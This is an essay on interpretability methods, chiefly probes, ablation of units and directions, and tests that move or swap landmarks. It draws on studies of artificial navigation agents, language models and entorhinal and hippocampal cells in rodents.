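A probe can read landmark information that the actor doesn't use to choose its next action. Suppose an actor computes a score for each of four actions as a weighted sum of the activity of 64 units, then converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at most three independent combinations of the units affect the next action. The layer's activity can vary in at least 61 other independent ways without changing the probabilities. A probe could read landmark information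 from this variation even though the information wouldn't affect the next action. The information might still reach the critic or affect later steps through the agent's memory.

Information may also remain in a layer only because nothing removed it, as in the untrained networks. The network may instead carry several copies of the information and rely on one of them.

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) combined probes, single-unit correlations and ablation in a navigation task. The language model LLaMA-3.1-8B had to move an agent to a goal on a 5 by 5 grid, which the prompt described in one of six formats, including coordinates, a drawing made of symbols, and prose. Linear probes predicted the positions of the agent and the goal better than chance from every layer. But a probe trained on one format mostly failed on the others, which means that much of what it had learned was specific to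 that format.

Martorell therefore looked for single units whose activity correlated with a spatial feature in all six formats. There were 448 such units for the agent's horizontal position, 258 for its vertical position and 373 for whether it was at the edge of the grid. Another 286 correlated with whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal, compared with 12 when Martorell shuffled the units' identities between formats. Those 286 units were also more active, on average, during 200 questions about space than during 200 other questions, which suggests that their activity wasn't specific to the grid.

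Silencing them barely changed the model's success rate. It reached the goal in 55% of trials, compared with 59% when intact and 62% when the position units were silenced. These differences are too small to interpret, since the intact model had succeeded in 66% of 100 earlier trials with the same format, but the results are evidence against a large effect. When Martorell instead silenced every unit that correlated with correct moves in that format, 59.7% of all the units tested, the model could not produce coherent answers. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model used spatial information spread across many units, because silencing a few may have left enough of that information intact, and silencing most of them disrupted the model's output in general.

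### Units and directions

Removing a direction is a middle option between those extremes. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across a layer's units, such as the difference vector. A feature of the input may correspond to a direction even if no single unit is dedicated to it.

One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Imagine that two units have to represent a pink wall, a doorway and a corner:

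$$\text{pink} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{doorway} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad \text{corner} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. When only the pink wall is present, the pink reading is 1 and the other two are 0. If the wall and a doorway appear together, both readings drop to 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks and found that a network could also compute with features stored this way.

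Superposition makes single-unit labels unreliable. In the example, unit 1's activity rises for a pink wall and falls for a doorway or a corner, so the label "landmark unit" describes only part of what it does. Gurnee and colleagues found many units with several unrelated roles, particularly in the early layers of language models.

When a feature is spread over many units, each unit is also nearly dispensable. Suppose the landmark raises each of 64 units by 0.5, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Any single unit has a d' of 0.5 and detects the landmark with 60% accuracy. All 64 together have a d' of $0.5\sqrt{64} = 4$ and an accuracy of 97.7%. Leaving out one unit lowers the accuracy to 97.6%, and leaving out half lowers it only to 92%.

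To remove the landmark from all 64 units at once, the researcher can project out the difference vector:

$$a' = a - \frac{c^\top a}{c^\top c}\,c$$

Projecting out the difference vector makes the average activations identical with and without the landmark, so every linear probe has a d' of zero. Projecting out the best probe's weights is less thorough. In the earlier two-unit example, it would leave both units with a contrast of 0.5 and a d' of 0.25. The difference vector can therefore be a poor detector of the landmark and still be the right direction to remove. But removing it also removes anything else that varies along that direction, which in the two-unit example means all of unit 1's activity. Information that a linear probe can't detect may also survive, such as the left-or-right response of unit D in the earlier table.

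The cheese maze fits this picture, since zeroing channel 55 alone affected the mouse much less than subtracting the whole cheese vector did.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two kinds of removal in a small language model with 125 million weights. Some of its units combine two signals by an explicit rule, "A and B" or "A and not B", which makes a few of them easy to interpret. One unit in the lowest layer separates frequent tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words, such as "Nintendo". Removing it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, roughly a 0.1% change in the probability of a typical token.

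Removing the direction for frequent words from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Removing each direction also did more damage at the positions it tracks than elsewhere, by a factor of 1.6 for frequent words and 4.2 for sentence boundaries. Oskin concludes that researchers who ablate single units in a redundant network will systematically underestimate how much a feature matters.

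That conclusion is plausible, but the ratios exaggerate the contrast. They compare the effect of removing one direction with the effect of removing another, whereas the single-unit result is an absolute increase in loss. If removing a random direction raised the loss by only 0.00001 nats, an effect 148 times as large would still be only about 0.0015 nats.

A random direction is also a weak control. The layer's output has 768 numbers, so a random direction contains on average 1/768 of the total variance. If the direction for frequent words contained 10% of the variance, removing it would remove about 77 times as much variance as removing a random one, and much of the extra damage could come from that difference alone. A fairer control would be an unrelated direction with the same variance. Anyone who removes a landmark's difference vector needs the same control, because a direction chosen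 for its large contrast will often have a large variance.

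## What exactly the unit responds to

Even a perfectly matched pair doesn't show what a unit is responding to. If the landmark is a pink pillar, the unit might respond to that particular pillar, to any object of that kind, to the color pink, or to anything in that location. It might also respond to a reward that the pillar marks or a left turn that it prompts. Each of these could produce the same difference in activity with and without the pillar.

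In this example, a pink pillar stands on the left side of an arena, with a reward next to it. Six units each have an activation that rises from 0 to 1 when the pillar appears. The agent has also learned to expect a reward next to a green pillar or a pink ball. This table gives each unit's activation in five more tests.

| What the unit responds to | Pillar and reward moved to the right | Green pillar | Pink ball | Pillar without reward | Agent starts at the opposite end |
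|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pink pillar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The colour pink | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Something in that place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turning left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth test, the agent has learned that the reward is gone. In the fifth, the pillar is on the agent's right, so the agent has to turn the other way. No two rows are the same, so the five tests together identify all six units, although no single test does. Real units often respond to combinations, such as a pink object in a particular place, and identifying those units requires combining the tests.

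### Moving the object

The entorhinal cortex is a brain region next to the hippocampus that helps animals keep track of where they are. In *Object-vector coding in the medial entorhinal cortex*, Høydal, Skytøen and colleagues (2019) recorded cells there while mice explored a box with an object in it. They found many "object-vector cells", which each fire when the mouse is at a certain distance and direction from an object. For example, a cell might fire whenever the mouse is 20 cm north of the object, wherever the object is.

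Andersson, Moser and Moser (2021), in *Visual stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells*, used three recordings to identify such cells. The box was empty in the first, held a tower of Duplo bricks in the second, and held the same tower in a new place in the third. A cell first had to fire somewhere in the box where it had not fired when the box was empty. This ordinary comparison with and without the object only produced a list of candidates here.

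The researchers then mapped each candidate's firing rate by distance $d$ and direction $\theta$ from the tower. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the maps before and after the move, the cell's score is

$$S = \mathrm{corr}\big(m_1(d,\theta),\, m_2(d,\theta)\big)$$

A cell that fires in a fixed part of the box gets a low score, because moving the tower changes how far away and in what direction that part is from the tower. A cell's score also had to exceed 99% of the scores the researchers got after shifting the cell's firing times along the mouse's path. Of 492 cells, 67 passed this and the other criteria, whereas only about five would pass the 99% threshold by chance.

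Moving the landmark matters because an object can affect many more cells than the ones that track it. In *Object-centered population coding in CA1 of the hippocampus*, Nagelhus, Andersson and colleagues found that adding an object affected most of the cells they recorded in CA1, but only a few fired at the object or at a fixed distance and direction from it. If every cell whose activity differed with and without the object were called an "object cell", the label would cover most of the cells they recorded.

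The same maps would work for an artificial agent, using activations instead of firing rates. Liu and Borisyuk's pink wall always blocked the same shortcut, so their recordings cannot distinguish a response to the wall from a response to something else at that place. Moving the landmark is less informative for a convolutional channel, because its activation will usually move with whatever the channel responds to.

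Object-vector cells also show that a response to an object need not depend on currently seeing it. Høydal and colleagues found that the cells kept their preferred distance and direction when the mouse faced away from the object. In the dark, the firing of 21 cells became less consistent but still carried more information about location than expected by chance, perhaps because the mice kept track of their own movements. The cells responded to objects suspended above the floor as well as to standing ones, so the object did not have to block the mouse's path.

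### Swapping the object for something simpler

When Høydal and colleagues put two to six objects in the box at once, each cell responded similarly to all of them. On average, a cell's preferred direction from an object differed from its typical one by about 4 degrees, and its preferred distance by 2.5 cm. Making an object longer, wider or taller did not significantly change the firing rates. These cells therefore seem to respond to objects in general, which comparing activity with and without a single tower could not have shown.

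Andersson and colleagues tested how little would still count as an object. They sank the tower halfway into the wall of the box, then all the way, so that only a flat surface showed. In 30 object-vector cells, the firing rate in the expected area was about as high for the flat surface as for the freestanding tower. A transparent film over a tower-sized hole in the wall also activated the cells, though less strongly.

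Finally, they replaced the tower with a strip of tape in dark grey, grey or white. Firing increased in 34 of 42 comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent, because they came from only 14 cells, each tested with all three shades. When the shades were analysed separately, only white had a statistically significant effect. With so few cells, the experiment cannot rule out weaker responses to the two grey strips.

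Høydal and colleagues had seen something similar when they placed long walls inside the box. Many cells responded to points on the wall, often its ends, rather than to its whole length. A visible edge or a patch of contrast may be enough to activate these cells. If so, the label "object" describes the usual source of the contrast rather than the feature the cells respond to.

Researchers could reduce the pink wall in the same way, to a pink stripe or a single pink sight line, and record when each unit stops responding. They should do this in more than one layer. *The dentate gyrus efficiently converges LEC and MEC inputs* reports that many of the entorhinal cells that send signals to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, respond to several objects, while object-tuned cells in the dentate gyrus usually respond to only one.

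### Removing some cues and keeping the reward

A researcher can remove some of the landmarks on a track and keep the rest as a control. In *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex* (2020), Kinkhabwala, Gu and colleagues trained mice to run along 8-metre virtual tracks, past pairs of identical towers (the cues), to a water reward. They recorded 789 cells and compared each cell's firing along the track, $r(x)$, with a template $c(x)$ that was 1 at each cue and 0 elsewhere.

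Cells often fired a little before or after a cue, so the researchers first shifted the template by the distance $\delta$ that best aligned it with the firing. They then calculated the correlation separately around each of the $K$ cues and averaged the results:

$$\text{cue score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{corr}_k\big(r(x),\,c(x-\delta)\big)$$

About 13% of the cells scored above a threshold that 5% of shuffled recordings also exceeded. Chance could therefore account for as many as 39 of the roughly 103 "cue cells", so the score alone is weak evidence about any particular cell.

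In a more convincing test, Kinkhabwala and colleagues removed the last three cues, left the start of the track unchanged and delivered the water in the same place. In 65 cue cells, the match between firing and cue positions fell sharply in the altered part but not in the unchanged part. If the researchers had only selected cells that scored high by chance, the match should have fallen in both parts. Expected reward does not explain the pattern, because the water still arrived in the same place. Running speed does not explain it either, since the mice tended to slow down only at the last cue.

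The cues came in matching pairs, so this experiment could not show whether a cell responded to the left tower, the right tower or both. On another track with different cues on each side, the researchers identified 281 cells that responded to cues on one side or the other, and only 14 passed the test for both sides. When they recorded the same cells on two different tracks, more cells than expected by chance were cue cells on both.

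A unit that meets the definition of a cue unit in one environment may still look like something else in another. In a real arena, most of the cue cells had irregular but stable firing patterns that did not fit the standard definitions of grid or border cells. *Entorhinal Neurons Exhibit Cue Locking in Rodent VR* reports a similar population and notes that such cells could fire at several places along a track, as researchers also expect grid cells to do.

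### When "absent" means "no longer there"

A system with memory can respond differently to a place where a landmark used to be than to a place that was always empty. Tsao, Moser and Moser (2013), in *Traces of Experience in the Lateral Entorhinal Cortex*, recorded from the lateral entorhinal cortex of rats exploring an arena that contained objects on only some trials. Some cells fired at the objects, while others fired at places where objects had been on earlier trials and generally did not respond to an object while it was there.

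The contrast of such a "trace cell" depends on which empty arena the researcher uses for comparison. These three units are invented.

| Unit | Never present | Present | Removed | Present minus never | Present minus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Object with memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who recorded first with the object and then without it might conclude that the object suppresses the trace unit, and would miss the third unit. Someone who recorded in the reverse order would miss the trace unit. Waiting between recordings may not help, because *Functional properties of medial and lateral entorhinal cortex* (2015), a doctoral thesis, describes trace cells whose traces lasted more than two weeks.

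It is not clear what a trace cell's firing means. *A neural-level model of spatial memory and imagery* suggests that it may signal a mismatch between the remembered object and its absence. A simple memory signal, by contrast, should persist while the object is present. Not all object cells show memory. *Dynamics of place, boundary and object encoding in rat anterior claustrum* describes cells in another brain region that followed a glass bottle to each new position and did not keep firing at the old one. Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, reviews cells that respond to boundaries and also have a capacity for memory.

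An artificial agent usually starts each episode with its memory reset, so it cannot carry a trace of the landmark from the previous episode. It can still carry one within an episode, and its weights reflect how often the landmark appeared in training. To check for a trace within an episode, a researcher could remove the pink wall midway and compare the unit's activity afterward with its activity in an episode that never had the wall. If the agent makes the same movements in both, any difference in activity must come from the wall's earlier presence.

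### Moving the reward

A unit that seems to respond to a landmark may be responding to a reward next to it. In *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023) found that separate groups of cells in mice were active as the mouse approached a reward, as it consumed the reward and as it left. When the researchers moved the reward, the activity of all three groups immediately shifted to the new location. If a landmark had always stood beside the reward, comparing recordings with both present and both absent could have made any of these cells look like landmark cells.

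Issa and colleagues also used light to suppress activity in the lateral entorhinal cortex, which disrupted the mice's learning of the new reward location. This is evidence that the region matters for that learning, but it does not show that any one of the three groups does.

Moving the reward alone does not show whether the unit responds to value or to action, because the agent also has to move differently. Starting the agent on the other side of the landmark can change the action separately, as in the fifth test for the pink pillar.

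### One set of channels for four objects

A master's thesis project at the University of Cape Town got an unexpected result from swapping objects. The project extended the cheese-maze study to an agent with several targets. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained its network, which has five convolutional layers, for about 800 million steps.

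The researchers recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze. At each step, they made four versions of the image, with one of three keys or the gem at the end of the route, and averaged each channel's activation over all spatial positions in the channel. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths. As the agent walked, a channel's activations for different objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

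Those correlations are weak evidence about whether a channel distinguishes the objects. All four recordings have the same maze and the same walk, so a channel that tracked only the agent's position would have a correlation of 1. The gap between a channel's four curves is the evidence that it distinguishes the objects, and a correlation doesn't measure that gap. The gap might also reflect colour, and the researchers would need to test keys in new colours, or new objects in the old colours, to find out.

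Individual channels in the first layer could identify particular objects with over 90% accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. Yet a linear probe trained on the whole layer identified the current target only 20% of the time. A probe can use just the best single channel by giving all the others a weight of zero, so it should be able to do at least as well as that channel on the same task. Either the two tests measured different things or training failed to find a good probe.

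Probes on the next three layers identified the current target with 97% to 99% accuracy. Because the agent nearly always collects the keys in the same order, a probe could do this by detecting which keys are still in the maze. Accuracy for the agent's direction of movement was already 64% in the third convolutional layer and peaked at 67% in a later layer. The researchers conclude that the network first identifies a target and then computes how to reach it, but the shift from target to direction is only modest in these results.

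Their interventions are more informative. In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time without intervention. When the researchers zeroed the activations in the parts of the layer corresponding to three of the arms, the agent went to the fourth every time. It still avoided those three arms after they shuffled the objects. Changing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

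The researchers think these channels use strongly negative activations to mark places the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. If they are right, a channel that seems to respond to the blue key is responding to a place the agent still has to visit, and someone who removed only the blue key would mislabel the channel.

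The agent could instead be avoiding what looks like a dead end, since zeroing part of a layer may also erase the information that a corridor there is open. Zeroing an empty stretch of corridor on the way to an object would test this. The rise in activation could also be a response to keys disappearing from the image. The researchers could test this by adding a spare key that is visible but no longer needed because its lock is already open.

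They also found that adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent go first to the green key 94% of the time. This fits their account, because activations are less negative later in an episode, when green is the next target. But subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time, which they cannot fully explain.

Superposition might have hidden separate signals for each object, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features also responded to several objects at different strengths. Most of the results come from one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The negative marking also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of particular channels changed.

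### Belief or motive

A unit can respond to an object's location without making the agent want to go there. In the comments on the 2023 forum post, a reader asked why the team described channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. The channel might simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, and changing that belief would also redirect the mouse.

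One member of the team replied that a motivation has to be made of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" means whatever part of the network draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese, and channel 55 is included in that part. The team also thought that different channels encouraged cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so the channels would do more than record the same location interchangeably.

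The reader accepted that motives reduce to simpler operations but still saw a practical difference. Changing a belief redirects an agent only as long as its plans depend on that belief in a predictable way. In a more capable agent, the same edit could have very different effects. The team agreed.

Part of the dispute is about words, but an experiment could settle the rest. Let $\ell$ be +1 if the cheese is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Let $v$ be +1 if the agent benefits from reaching the cheese and −1 if the cheese is harmful. The push towards the left is then

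$$u = v\,\ell$$

A belief about location should track $\ell$, while a motive to go left should track $u$. In the original mazes the cheese was always good, so $v$ was always +1 and $\ell$ and $u$ were identical. A researcher could train a new agent in mazes where the floor's colour shows whether the cheese is good or harmful, then put the cheese on the right and set the unit to +1.

| Cheese | If the unit holds $\ell$ | If the unit holds $u$ |
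|---|---|---|
| Good | Agent goes left | Agent goes left |
| Harmful | Agent goes right | Agent goes left |

Only harmful cheese separates the two. An agent that wrongly "believes" harmful cheese is on the left should go right to avoid it.

In the existing network, the cheese still affected the middle layers at distances where it no longer influenced the mouse's choices. A signal that persists when the mouse ignores the cheese is more like a belief than a motive. But this is only weak evidence about channel 55, because the measurement covered whole layers.

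There may also be no unit that represents the motive. If $v$ never changes, training can build it into the weights that connect the cheese's location to the mouse's movements. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes attempts to redirect an agent in a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. Using probes to find and change the agent's intermediate goals had little success, but adjusting a small subset of its weights changed which rewards it pursued.

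### When a unit represents the landmark

Philosophers usually require more than a response to the landmark before they say that a unit represents it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Jacqueline Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for part of a language model to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the rest of the model uses that information, and it can misrepresent the property. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) similarly discusses correlation, a causal role in behaviour, and a purpose, which provides a standard by which a representation can be wrong.

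Suppose a unit in the pink-wall agent is active in 90 of 100 episodes with the wall and 5 of 100 without it. If the wall is present half the time, the information that the unit's activity $A$ carries about the wall $L$ is

$$I(A;L) = H(A) - H(A\mid L) \approx 0.62 \text{ bits}$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and a perfect detector would carry 1 bit. The unit clearly meets the first condition. But in the training mazes the wall is present exactly when the shortcut is closed, so the unit carries the same 0.62 bits about the closed shortcut. Information alone cannot determine which of the two it represents.

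The second condition is that changing the unit's activity has an effect that fits the label. Switching the unit on in an open maze should make the agent take the long way round, and switching it off in a closed maze should make the agent head for the blocked shortcut. If either change just makes the agent turn in circles, the unit affects behaviour, but there is no evidence that the network uses it as a sign of the wall.

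A researcher can look for errors in the five episodes in which the unit is active without the wall. If the agent takes the open shortcut, the activity may be noise that later units ignore. If it takes the long way, it is behaving as though the wall were there, as expected if the unit misrepresents the wall as present. Before concluding that it does, the researcher should check whether the wall was there earlier in the episode. If it was, the activity could be a correct memory of the wall, as in a trace cell.

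Even a long detour does not prove that the unit misrepresented the wall. It may respond both to pink walls and to white walls seen from a sharp angle. If it represents "a pink wall or a white wall at a sharp angle", its response was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem: if a unit represents whatever activates it, it can never misrepresent anything. Training offers a solution, because it presumably preserved the unit's response for helping the agent avoid the closed shortcut, not for responding to white walls.

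The agent's training is less helpful for choosing between "pink wall" and "closed shortcut". A researcher could test the unit in the two mazes missing from the two-by-two design, one with a white barrier and one with a pink open gap. If the unit responds to only one of them, the choice is fairly easy. If it responds to both, "closed shortcut" fits the agent's rewards better, since pink by itself earned no reward. But one could equally say that the unit's function is to detect pink and that later units infer the barrier. Experiments might never settle which description is right. A researcher can still report that the unit responds to pink and to barriers, and that activating it makes the agent take the long way round.
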